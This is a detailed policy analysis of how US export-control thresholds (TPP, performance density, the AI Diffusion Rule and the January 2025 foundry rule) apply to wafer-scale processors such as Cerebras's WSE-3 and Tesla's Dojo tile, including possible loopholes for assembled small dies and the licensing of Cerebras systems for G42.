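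Kundu and colleagues reach a conclusion more favorable to Cerebras, finding that a rack of CS-3s does about seven times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as a rack of H100s and about twice as much as a rack of B200s. Both results depend on Cerebras's advertised 125 petaflops. On dense figures, the CS-3 rack ranks last, with 0.68 petaflops per kilowatt, compared with 0.77 for the H100 rack and 1.26 for the B200 rack.

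### What a ceiling on each chip does

The wafer is one circuit and the H100s are sixteen, but all of them are in 3A090.a, so the exporter faces the same licence requirement for most destinations.

China is different, because the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case only for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and meet a memory limit. A WSE-3's TPP of 250,000 fits under the TPP ceiling only if it is spread over at least twelve chips. Twelve of AMD's MI325X have a combined TPP of 249,600. The ceiling applies to each chip separately, so an exporter could also apply to send a hundred H200s, which together have more than six times the wafer's TPP. The policy also caps a product's shipments to China at half of its US shipments, but that still allows a large number of H200s because they sell so well.

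This isn't only a problem for Cerebras. A B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, is over both limits. Half a B200, with one of its two dies, would have a TPP of 18,000 and 4 terabytes per second, and would be under both. (BIS still wouldn't review it case by case, since nobody was selling such a chip in January 2026.)

The policy therefore puts integrated designs at a disadvantage. Nvidia can link eight H200s in a server to work on one model, and each still counts separately. A single wafer with the same total computing power counts as one chip and exceeds the limit. A company choosing between the two designs would have a reason to prefer separate chips, even if the product were otherwise worse.

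### What close connections are worth

The best defence of the ceiling is that computing power is worth more when its parts are closely connected. Kundu and colleagues explain that Cerebras's wiring across the saw lines gives cores on neighbouring dies the same bandwidth as cores on the same die. The distances are very short, and the signals don't leave a package. Sixteen GPUs have to divide up a job and exchange results over slower links, and they do less useful work whenever they wait. On this view, a wafer can do more useful work than separate GPUs with the same total TPP.

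Kundu and colleagues compared specifications without running any programs, but others have measured performance. The most striking result is a 2024 simulation of metals on a WSE-2, reported by researchers from Cerebras and the Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories. It used one core for each of about 800,000 atoms and completed up to 179 times as many time steps per second as Frontier, a supercomputer built from GPUs. Frontier can do far more arithmetic in total, but a problem this small can't use that capacity. Once each GPU has only a few atoms to work on, communication takes up most of the time and adding GPUs stops helping. All three laboratories work on nuclear weapons, so an export-control official might well care about this kind of speed.

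For language models, the advantage is smaller and costs more TPP. In May 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 2,500 tokens per second for a single user on Cerebras hardware. It measured about 1,040 on a server with eight B200s. But this wasn't a comparison of equal computing power. The eight B200s have a total TPP of 288,000, a little more than one WSE-3. Holding the whole model in on-wafer memory takes at least 19 WSE-3s at 16 bits per parameter, or 10 at 8 bits, which is roughly 9 to 16 times the TPP of the server. Cerebras bought speed that the GPUs couldn't match at the time, and used much more arithmetic hardware to do it. (One user's speed also reveals little about how many users each system could serve at once.)

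The defence looks weakest for training large models, because engineers have become good at dividing that work among GPUs. Kundu and colleagues write that one WSE-3 with enough external memory can hold a model of 10 trillion parameters, and that fitting the same model in GPU memory would take 417 B200s. They note that their comparison ignores training time. The 417 B200s have a combined TPP of about 15 million, roughly equal to that of 60 WSE-3s, so the single wafer would take about 60 times as long if both ran equally efficiently.

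A wafer's close connections could justify counting it as more than 15.6 H100s. It's much harder to justify a policy that allows case-by-case review for a hundred H200s but not for one wafer. That policy would make sense if the main worry were small, fast simulations, but BIS names the H200 as its benchmark and discusses AI. BIS doesn't offer this defence when it explains the policy, and the policy sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth.

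### Adding up TPP across a country

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious attempt to control total numbers of chips. Until then, the Bureau had mostly been concerned with small numbers of advanced chips reaching particular countries. The rule also set out to limit how many chips most other countries could accumulate.

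The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners could generally get chips without a licence in those places, if they certified certain things. BIS left the strict rules for Macau and D:5 countries, such as China, as they were. Everywhere else, including the UAE, there were allotments:

- **Small orders:** a buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence.
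- **Countries:** for larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the chips in a country reached 790,000,000 TPP, a total meant to last from 2025 to 2027. BIS could double it for a government that gave security assurances.
- **Approved companies:** a company that passed a security review could have its own allotment in each country, on top of the country's. It started at 633,000,000 TPP and rose every quarter until 2027. BIS chose these figures to stay about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

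BIS told applicants to add up the TPP of each integrated circuit, using the technical notes to 3A090. Dense speeds therefore apply, and the conversion is simple division:

| Allotment | TPP | CS-3s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26,900,000 | 107 | 1,681 |
| One country, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 3,160 | 49,375 |
| One country, doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 6,320 | 98,750 |
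| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 2,532 | 39,562 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 20,256 | 316,500 |

The uncertainty about the WSE-3's speed matters more for allotments than for classification. A country's basic allotment could be anywhere from 2,450 to 3,950 CS-3s. Mistakenly using the advertised sparse speed would give a figure of only 395.

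BIS also limited where approved companies from the partner countries could put their chips. They could place at most 25 per cent of their total TPP outside the partner group, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it. US companies had to keep at least half of their TPP in the United States. For a company whose chips add up to 1.6 billion TPP, the 7 per cent limit allowed either 448 CS-3s or 7,000 H100s in any one such country.

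This approach treats a wafer and separate chips alike only if both are counted. In that case, 250,000 TPP uses the same share of an allotment on one circuit as on sixteen. But BIS counted only chips in 3A090.a and products containing them, so a chip still had to meet the per-chip test to be included in the total. A WSE-2 would have counted for 120,000 TPP, while its 84 dies would have counted for nothing if sold separately.

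None of these allotments applies today, and BIS never enforced them. BIS's decision not to enforce them led to a legal dispute about whether an announcement was enough. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), addressed the question in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), GAO considered the announcement itself a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. In Pillsbury's view, the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect at that point. BIS settled the matter by formally rescinding the rule in November 2026.

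The relevant threshold for total computing power is now the November rule's 12,000,000 TPP, or 48 WSE-3s, for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The total again depends on connections, but between buildings rather than dies. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Two sites that each supply 30 WSE-3s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies would therefore exceed the threshold only if they were linked in this way.

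### When a group of CS-3s becomes a supercomputer

BIS's definition of a supercomputer contains an older test based on total computing power. A system qualifies if, within 41,600 cubic feet, it has a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers.

Cerebras doesn't advertise a 64-bit speed, so the 32-bit test is the relevant one. If the WSE-3 runs 32-bit arithmetic at a quarter of its dense 16-bit speed, as XPU.pub estimated, it does about 3.9 petaflops, and 52 CS-3s would reach the test's supercomputer threshold. The number of CS-3s needed could be as low as 40 if the wafer's clock is faster than it seems, or around 100 if each core does no more 32-bit arithmetic per cycle than a WSE-2 core.

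Fifty-two CS-3s fit easily within the volume limit. At two machines to a rack, they fill 26 racks. With 104 cubic feet allowed for each rack and the floor around it, they need about 2,700 cubic feet, less than 7 per cent of the limit. Cerebras has built clusters of 64 machines. A cluster that size reaches at most about 120 petaflops with CS-2s, so it isn't a supercomputer under the definition. With CS-3s it reaches about 250 petaflops and probably is one.

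The table compares this with Nvidia's chips. The GB300 is from Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the B200's generation. The figures are for one GPU.

| | Speed that counts (petaflops) | Number needed | Their combined TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-2 | 1.9 at 32 bits | 106 | 13 million |
| CS-3 | about 3.9 at 32 bits | 52 | 13 million |
| H100 | 0.067 at 64 bits | about 1,500 | 24 million |
| GB300 | about 0.08 at 32 bits | about 2,500 | 150 million |

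By this measure, Cerebras machines count as a supercomputer at about half the TPP that H100s need and less than a tenth of what GB300s need. The gap comes mostly from the age of the definition and has little to do with the wafer being one circuit. The definition was written when supercomputers mostly ran scientific simulations, which need long numbers. Nvidia has since made its AI chips much faster on short numbers but hardly any faster on long ones, so buyers can assemble a lot of AI computing power before it counts as a supercomputer.

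Nvidia's chips have a fast mode called TF32 that accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them before multiplying. If BIS counted TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, about 400 H100s or 160 GB300s would be enough, and the wafers would get the more generous treatment. TF32 probably shouldn't count, since the rounded numbers are barely more precise than 16-bit ones.

### Approvals for the "equivalent" of Nvidia chips

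US officials sometimes express total computing power in Nvidia chips instead of TPP. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department said that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The department didn't explain how to calculate the GB300 equivalent of other chips.

BIS also used the word in January 2026, when it described its China policy as covering the H200 "and its equivalents". There the meaning is clear, because BIS gave two limits and any chip below both can meet the technical part of the test. An approval for 35,000 equivalents needs something else, an exchange rate between chips, and the answer for a wafer depends enormously on which one BIS uses:

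| Basis for the conversion | GB300 | WSE-3 | WSE-3s equivalent to 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 60,000 | 250,000 | 8,400 |
| Dense 16-bit speed | 2.5 petaflops | 15.6 petaflops | 5,600 |
| Advertised (sparse) 16-bit speed | 5 petaflops | 125 petaflops | 1,400 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 13 |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 44 GB | 229,000 |

The two memory rows are mostly a warning. They compare high-bandwidth memory with SRAM, and neither row alone would be a sensible basis for licensing. But even the conversions based on arithmetic performance differ by a factor of six.

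The TPP and dense-speed rows differ because of the GB300's 4-bit mode. That mode does 15 petaflops of dense arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 60,000, while the 16-bit mode gives 40,000. An exporter has to use the higher figure. Converting by TPP therefore counts the GB300's 4-bit speed even if the customer plans to train models at 16 bits, where a wafer replaces more GB300s.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department's approval counts single GPUs or GB300 units containing two GPUs each. Kundu and colleagues describe the GB300's predecessor, the GB200, as two B200 GPUs joined to an ordinary processor, and the GB300 has the same layout. If the department meant 35,000 of these units, the approval covers 70,000 GPUs and every number in the last column doubles. Its phrase "Blackwell chips" suggests that it meant single GPUs, but the phrase could mean either.

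No official conversion appears to be public. TPP is the best guess, since BIS used it for the totals in the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule. The licences may specify a method, but BIS doesn't normally publish them.

If BIS uses TPP, the limit would hardly restrict a customer who bought only Cerebras machines. It would allow 8,400 CS-3s, which would cost about $21 billion at the price Kundu and colleagues estimate. Converting by the speed Cerebras advertises would lower the limit to 1,400 machines, or about $3.5 billion, because each machine would count for more of the limit.

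## Wafer-sized systems assembled from many small dies

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to a chip as shipped. In principle, a buyer could import dies that each fall below the thresholds and later join them into a wafer-sized system. This is the strongest candidate for a loophole in the per-chip rules, and it was probably fairly serious until January 2025, when BIS issued a rule for chip factories and packaging firms that closes most of it. Some gaps remain, mainly for dies that a trusted designer sells unpackaged and for dies made on older processes.

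### How system-on-wafer packaging works

Cerebras leaves its wafer uncut and has to design around the defects. The maker of a system-on-wafer cuts up ordinary wafers, tests the dies, discards the bad ones and wires the good ones together on a new wafer-sized base. The dies can be of different kinds, such as logic and high-bandwidth memory, which is hard to do on a single piece of silicon. The drawback is that the maker has to place and connect dozens of dies without damaging any.

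The best-known example is the "training tile" of Dojo, a supercomputer that Tesla built to train its self-driving software. Tesla's presentation *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training* describes a tile with 25 compute dies, called D1s, and 40 input/output dies. TSMC sets the D1s in a five-by-five grid on a carrier wafer and connects them with its "integrated fan-out" wiring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production*. TSMC announced in 2024 that the tile was in mass production.

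XPU.pub (2025) reported in August 2025 that Tesla had cancelled the second version of Dojo a month after its chips entered production, along with a planned third version, and that deployments of the first had been small. The third version was back on Tesla's roadmap by November 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* says it will use several chiplets with stacked high-bandwidth memory. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) calls this a major departure from the system-on-wafer design and says Tesla gave no performance figures or dates.

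TSMC is still planning a more capable version for other customers. TrendForce's *Fueled by AI Demand, TSMC Targets its System-on-Wafer Manufactured with CoWoS* (2024) says this version will use CoWoS, TSMC's existing method for mounting logic dies and memory stacks side by side, and will enter mass production in 2027. 3D InCites reports that TSMC repeated that date in 2025.

The biggest CoWoS package that TSMC planned to mass-produce in 2026 is 5.5 times the reticle limit, with yields above 98 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). The system-on-wafer would be much larger, at more than 40 reticles with the equivalent of 64 memory stacks, according to SemiWiki.

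Eight Nvidia B200s have 64 memory stacks in total. A wafer with the logic and memory of eight B200s would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 288,000. Its DRAM bandwidth would be about 64 terabytes per second (TB/s), ten times the limit in BIS's January 2026 policy for China. The DRAM measure would therefore count this wafer's memory, although it doesn't count the memory on a Cerebras wafer. Assembling the wafer from separate GPUs wouldn't avoid the controls, because each GPU is far over the thresholds on its own.

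### The numbers for Dojo

The same is true of Dojo. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla Packs 50 Billion Transistors Onto D1 Dojo Chip* gives the D1 an area of 645 square millimetres and a speed of 362 trillion operations per second on either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit mode gives the higher TPP:

- **TPP of one die:** 362 × 16 = 5,792.
- **Performance density of one die:** 5,792 ÷ 645 = 9.0.

A single D1 is therefore in 3A090.a under both the TPP test and the density test. (If it had only the 8-bit mode, its TPP would be 2,896 and its density 4.5, which would put it in the lighter 3A090.b.)

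| | One D1 | Dojo tile | WSE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 0.36 | 9.05 | 7.5 |
| TPP | 5,792 | 144,800 | 120,000 |
| Compute silicon (mm²) | 645 | 16,125 | 46,225 |
| Performance density | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| SRAM | 0.44 GB | 11 GB | 40 GB |
| External links | – | 36 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s |

The tile has a higher TPP than the WSE-2 with about a third of the silicon, but it has much less memory. Its density would be somewhat lower than 9.0 if the 40 input/output dies had non-planar transistors, because their area would then count. Its classification wouldn't change, because its TPP is 30 times the level at which density stops mattering.

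Dojo also exceeded the bandwidth threshold in the first version of 3A090, from October 2022, which apparently did not cover the WSE-2. The tile's external links have 60 times the threshold bandwidth. Chang and colleagues put the bandwidth across the middle of a tile at 10 TB/s. Divided among the five dies along the cut, that is 2 TB/s per die edge, more than three times the threshold.

### Is the tile one circuit or an assembly?

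Dojo's tile is controlled whether it counts as one circuit or as an assembly. As one circuit, it is a 3A090.a chip with a TPP of 144,800. As an assembly, it falls under 4A090 because it contains D1s. The classification matters for a tile made from dies that are each below the thresholds, because that tile would be controlled as one circuit but not as an assembly.

The definitions in the EAR depend mainly on whether an item is normally taken apart. The joined dies of a Dojo tile appear not to be, because TSMC connects them with wiring it builds at the factory, and a technician can't unplug one D1 die and put in another. Tesla called the tile perhaps the biggest organic multichip module in the industry, All About Circuits reports. That engineering claim has no legal force, but "multichip module" is a fair description, and BIS recognises "multichip" as a kind of integrated circuit.

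The dies in a multichip circuit must be bonded to a common "substrate". BIS defines that word broadly enough to include a sheet of material with wiring in it, so fan-out wiring should qualify even if it isn't a substrate in the usual sense. If it didn't qualify, the tile would still fit the definition of a hybrid circuit, much as a Cerebras wafer would. In either case, an exporter would add up TPP over the whole tile.

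Tesla uses "tile" to mean the complete module, including power delivery and cooling. Those parts can presumably be removed, so the module is best seen as an electronic assembly containing one very large circuit.

If a company instead mounted packaged chips in sockets on a wafer-sized base, so that a technician could swap them, the system would look much more like a circuit board, and each package could count separately. This design would also lose some of the technology's advantage, because removable connections take more room than permanent ones and carry less data in the same space.

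### The loophole, premise by premise

For small dies to provide a way around the controls, four things have to be true:

1. The dies are uncontrolled when someone ships them.
2. The buyer can get them joined at the scale of a wafer.
3. The result performs like a restricted product.
4. No other rule applies.

Some dies are clearly uncontrolled under the TPP and density thresholds, but Tesla's D1 is not one of them. For a data-centre die as large as the D1 to be uncontrolled, its density must be below 3.2, which means a TPP below 2,064. Twenty-five such dies would have a total TPP of at most 51,600, about a third of the TPP of Tesla's actual tile. That equals a little over three H100s, which is little computing power for the effort of assembling the dies.

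If there is a loophole, it is mostly for systems assembled from small dies, because performance density doesn't matter below a TPP of 1,600. At the H100's density, a die just under that limit takes up about 81 square millimetres. About 200 such dies would fit in the area of the tile's compute silicon, and their total TPP would be nearly 320,000, about 20 times that of an H100.

Joining 200 dies is much harder than joining 25. If each die has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the process and the product needs all of them, 78 per cent of 25-die products work but only 13 per cent of 200-die products do. At 99.9 per cent per die, 82 per cent of 200-die products work. A designer can reduce the losses by building in spare dies and routes around failures, as Tesla did to some extent. Even so, a buyer would need a packaging company with unusual skills. TSMC has them but is subject to the US rules,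 so a buyer trying to avoid those rules would presumably need a packager in China.

If someone did manage it, the result could perform very well. It's tempting to think that separately made dies must have far weaker connections than one continuous wafer, but Dojo suggests otherwise. Cerebras's published figures imply that each WSE-3 core can exchange a little over 7 gigabytes per second with each neighbour. A line through the middle of the wafer crosses about 950 cores, so the traffic across it is about 7 TB/s, in the same range as the Dojo tile's 10 TB/s. (This is a rough comparison, since the two companies may not count both directions in the same way.)

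Chang and colleagues report that Tesla's system kept a single copy of a model's parameters, spread across the system, and used those connections to copy each layer's parameters to the tiles just before they were needed. For one layer, every tile might hold the same parameters and work on different data, while for the next, the parameters might be split between tiles. Engineers usually try to keep the most demanding kinds of traffic inside one chip, but Tesla's software could let them cross from die to die.

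Tesla's experience also shows that good specifications don't guarantee a useful machine. The company had TSMC's help and legal access to every tool, and it promised to be among the world's five largest supercomputer operators by early 2024. But it deployed the system only on a small scale and cancelled the successor. XPU.pub notes that the tile had input/output and memory interface problems similar to Cerebras's. A buyer working around export controls would face the same difficulties with fewer suppliers.

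The idea isn't absurd, but whether it works as a loophole depends mostly on the fourth premise. Another rule has also applied since January 2025.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

Before 2025, chip factories relied on what their customers told them about a design and on a list of warning signs. One warning sign was a product with both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Read literally, this criterion would have missed every Cerebras wafer, because those wafers have trillions of transistors but no high-bandwidth memory.

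The Bureau of Industry and Security considered the old approach inadequate for several reasons. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds. Customers could lie about performance, and a factory might be unable to check because its contract prevented it from studying the design file or because performance is hard to work out from the file. If another company did the packaging, the factory might never see the final product. The bureau wrote that the risk was "not hypothetical" and that it had seen persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

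Its solution was to reverse the burden of proof. When a chip factory or a packaging company exports, reexports or transfers a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip is a 3A090.a item for data centres. The company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **The designer vouches for the chip.** An approved or authorised designer supplies a datasheet or other attestation showing that TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a.
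- **The factory packages the chip itself**, somewhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the final package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packaging company packages it** and makes the same attestation. BIS's original list has 24 of these companies, including TSMC, Amkor, ASE, Intel and Samsung.

The higher limits for packages without high-bandwidth memory cover exports completed in 2027 and in 2029 or later, but not in 2028, when the limit would apparently drop back to 30 billion.

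The last paragraph of the note contains a worse error. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that a chip bound for a package *exceeding* the limit is presumed to be controlled unless an approved designer attests otherwise. The regulation itself reads "below", which would apply the presumption to exactly the chips that the other paragraphs let through. BIS surely meant what it wrote in the preamble, but it reprinted the note in a February 2025 correction without fixing the error.

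The presumption concerns evidence, so a company that overcomes it does not get an exemption. A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors is still in 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more. BIS considers such a chip very unlikely, which may be a bit optimistic. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 16,000, so a chip with the same ratio and 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of 6,000.

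### Counting transistors on a wafer

BIS uses an estimated transistor count. For each die, the factory multiplies the area by the maximum number of transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre, so the result is usually too high. The overestimate is deliberate, because if it is under the limit, the factory can be confident that the real number is too. For close cases, the factory can use standard design tools to count the transistors in the chip's layout file.

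The packager then adds up the transistor counts of all the advanced logic dies in the final package, so splitting a chip into smaller dies does not lower the total if they are packaged together. For example, if a designer splits a chip into ten dies with a tenth of the transistors each, a package containing all ten still has the original count.

Here is the calculation for a D1, a Dojo tile and a WSE-3, using their real transistor counts:

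| | Transistors | Multiple of the 30 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| One D1 | 50 billion | 1.7 |
| Dojo tile, compute dies only | 1.25 trillion | 42 |
| WSE-3 | 4 trillion | 133 |

At the D1's average of about 78 million transistors per square millimetre, a package reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors with 387 square millimetres of silicon. Divided among a tile's 25 dies, that is about 15 square millimetres each, compared with the D1's 645. A wafer with the WSE-3's area could stay under the limit only with fewer than 650,000 transistors per square millimetre. Factories passed that density in the early 2000s, on processes so old that the presumption doesn't cover them.

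No wafer-sized product made on a modern process can pass the transistor test, whether it is one piece of silicon or many. The only other way to show that such a product is outside 3A090.a is the designer's attestation. Cerebras and Tesla are both approved designers, but an accurate datasheet for either company's product would show that it falls under 3A090.a.

Approval is still useful to Cerebras because, in the 2025 text, License Exception ACM covers 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorised designer designed them. The exception lets companies ship these chips to many private manufacturers for development, production or storage without an individual licence. The manufacturer can't be in Macau or a D:5 country, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there.

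### Authorised designers and the April 2026 deadline

BIS vets "approved" designers one by one, but "authorised" designers have an easier route, which BIS meant to be temporary. A designer qualifies as authorised if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and gives the factory certain information to pass on to BIS.

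That information includes a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer lacks a website, whether it is paying too much for the product, and whether the final destination is a freight-forwarding firm. A "yes" is a warning sign that the factory has to resolve before going ahead. Every quarter, the factory also reports which 3A090.a or presumed 3A090.a chips it sold to each authorised designer, and how many.

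The automatic status was due to end on 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which took effect on 7 April, replaced that date with 31 December 2026 wherever it appeared. After the new date, a designer will be authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It estimated that the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers.

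As amended in April, the note puts companies that applied early at a disadvantage, which BIS probably didn't intend. The 180 days run from the submission of the application rather than from the deadline. A designer that applied in June 2026 would run out of days before the new year, and would lose its authorised status as soon as the automatic status ended unless BIS had approved it by then. One that applied on 30 December would keep its status until late June 2027.

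The foundry rule remained in effect in mid-2026 while BIS wasn't enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule (Miller & Chevalier, 2026), and the November 2026 rule tightened it for some designers. The main difference now is where a licence is needed. Under the 2025 text, a chip covered by the presumption needed a licence for every destination. That worldwide requirement is gone, so the chip presumably needs a licence in the same cases as any other 3A090.a chip.

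### What the foundry rule leaves open

A Chinese company might design a small, dense die with a TPP of 1,500 and want TSMC to make it. Before 2025, TSMC could have shipped the bare dies to a Chinese packaging company if it believed the customer's figures and saw no warning signs. Now it needs a licence to do that. The designer isn't eligible for approved or authorised status, and a packager with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China isn't eligible for the approved list. Without a licence, either TSMC would have to package the dies itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved packaging company would have to do it. The note doesn't restrict where an approved company does the packaging. Each package would need to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. The designer could then buy the finished packages, but it could no longer join bare dies at wafer scale.

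For the version of the loophole that worried BIS, this is a good answer. It leaves three narrower possibilities.

The first involves an approved designer that truthfully attests that a die is outside 3A090.a. The note doesn't require the designer to say what the die will become part of. The presumption also applies only to factories and packaging companies, so it doesn't cover the designer's own later sales. If the designer sold the dies loose, a Chinese customer could try to join them. BIS has some protection because the companies on the list have a lot to lose. Applicants for approval must also describe the chips they plan to make and any known end uses, and agree to on-site reviews.

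The presumption also covers a packager that joins such dies when it exports the product or transfers it within a country, provided the EAR apply to the product. In principle, that could include a packager in China selling to a Chinese data centre, though it's hard to see how BIS would enforce this.

Older processes are another gap. The presumption doesn't cover planar dies, such as those made at 28 nm, and the transistor count excludes them. Since performance density probably has no value for planar silicon, a planar die may be uncontrolled as long as its TPP is below 4,800. This gap matters less than it seems to because Chinese factories can make 28 nm dies themselves.

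Finally, a buyer can connect finished packages that are each below the limits. This is ordinary clustering, which the foundry rule does not prevent.

Other parts of the EAR cover some of the remaining cases. BIS restricts items for supercomputers in China even when the items are below the 3A090 thresholds. It also has an Entity List of parties that need a licence for many more items. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing advanced chips, and in January 2025 it added another 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore. BIS can also tell a company that a particular product needs a licence, as the US government did with Nvidia's H20. The foundry rule confirms that BIS can do this for foreign-made products too. These powers depend on somebody noticing the problem, whereas the presumption applies to every shipment by default.

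### Chinese work on very large chips

China's best-documented hardware in the effort to build wafer-sized processors is a research prototype. In December 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, led by Xu Haobo and Sun Ninghui, published a paper on what it calls the Big Chip. According to the South China Morning Post, an early version named Zhejiang covers thousands of square millimetres and has 16 chiplets with 256 cores in total. The researchers say the design could grow to 100 chiplets and 1,600 cores.

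The Next Platform complains that the paper explains at length why such devices are needed but gives few details about the architecture, and doesn't specify whether a full-sized version would join chiplets, as Tesla does, or keep a wafer whole, as Cerebras does.

Zhejiang is a poor example of the small-die loophole. RISC-V International's *China researchers report 256 core, chiplet-based processor* (2024) says that the chiplets are made at 22 nm, a node too old to trigger the presumption. The cores follow RISC-V, an open standard for general-purpose processors, and are probably much too slow to matter under 3A090. To reach a TPP of 4,800 at 1 GHz, each of the 256 cores would have to do about 1,170 16-bit operations per cycle. With 1,600 cores, each would still have to do about 190, while a WSE-3 core, which Cerebras designed for AI, does 16.

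The prototype shows that Chinese researchers can connect 16 logic chiplets into one processor. That is relevant to whether a buyer in China could get dies joined, but a laboratory prototype with 16 chiplets is far from a commercial product with 200.

Researchers at Tsinghua University have also published work on wafer-scale computing, including a broad 2023 survey of the field and designs for running language models. These papers and simulations show expertise more than manufacturing ability.

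### Why TPP does not limit chips made in China

If a Chinese company designs a wafer-sized processor, has it made and packaged in China, and sells it there, the 3A090 thresholds have little practical effect. No chip crosses a border, so there is no natural point at which to require a licence. The EAR may technically apply if the factory used US equipment, but BIS has no easy way to stop the sale.

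The US limits these chips mainly by controlling the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send many kinds of lithography, etching and deposition equipment to Macau or a D:5 country, and has stricter rules for factories there that make logic at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors. In January 2025, BIS extended the controls to products that improve the resolution or alignment of older lithography machines. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make this equipment, added immersion lithography machines and other advanced tools to their own control lists in July 2023 and September 2024 respectively.

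Some of the equipment controls affect packaging directly. They cover machines that etch "through-silicon vias" at more than 7 micrometres per minute, keep the depth even across the wafer and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. These vias are vertical connections that pass through a die or a silicon base. Makers of high-bandwidth memory need them, as do makers of many packages that combine memory with logic. Fan-out packaging like Dojo's can do without them.

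A country can't get around these controls by making larger processors, because a larger processor uses more silicon. Suppose a Chinese factory could match the density of Cerebras's first wafer, about 1.3 TPP per square millimetre. One wafer-scale processor would then have a TPP of around 60,000, close to that of four H100s. Cutting the same wafer into ordinary chips would give about the same total. If a factory can produce only a limited number of good wafers a month, leaving them whole improves the connections between cores but doesn't increase the factory's total output of computing power.

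## Licensing Cerebras systems for G42 in the United Arab Emirates

From November 2023 to July 2026, Cerebras needed a licence to send its machines to G42 in Abu Dhabi because their wafers far exceed the 3A090 thresholds. It obtained licences for three generations of machine but hasn't published how many machines they cover. BIS then exempted G42 from the requirement until April 2027. The exemption reflected a change in how the US government treated the UAE and G42, not a drop in the wafers' performance.

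### G42 as a customer and investor

G42 owns the cloud company Core42 and is building a one-gigawatt computing cluster in the UAE for OpenAI. Its connection with Cerebras dates from 2021, when a G42 affiliate paid $40 million for 1 per cent of the company, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* (2025). In November 2021, before the US had any controls on AI chips, Cerebras announced that G42 would use its systems in its cloud business and research institute.

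G42 later became Cerebras's largest customer by far. It accounted for 83 per cent of revenue in 2023 and 87 per cent in the first half of 2024, according to the *Risk Factors* section of Cerebras's September 2024 prospectus. G42 had also committed to buying $1.43 billion of products by March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses*. That was more than ten times Cerebras's total revenue of $136.4 million for the first half of 2024. At about $2.5 million each, it would buy about 570 CS-3s if G42 spent it all on machines.

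By 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi was buying more from Cerebras than G42 was. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* attributes 62 per cent of Cerebras's revenue that year to MBZUAI and 24 per cent to G42, and describes the two customers as related.

G42's investment led to a separate review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign stakes in US companies for security risks. G42 had agreed to buy another $335 million of Cerebras's shares. Cerebras said in March 2025 that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The clearance covered ownership of Cerebras's shares and did not authorize any exports.

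(G42 may no longer be an investor. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported in December that it had disappeared from the list of investors, but The Circuit's *Cerebras raises $5.5B ahead of Nasdaq debut in landmark IPO* (2026) still expected it to profit from its 1 per cent.)

### The Condor Galaxy machines in the US

In July 2023, G42 and Cerebras announced Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine linked supercomputers. UAE Perspectives' *Cerebras* (2026) values the network at $900 million. The first machine, in Santa Clara, California, has 64 CS-2s. Their combined TPP is about 7.7 million, equal to that of 480 H100s.

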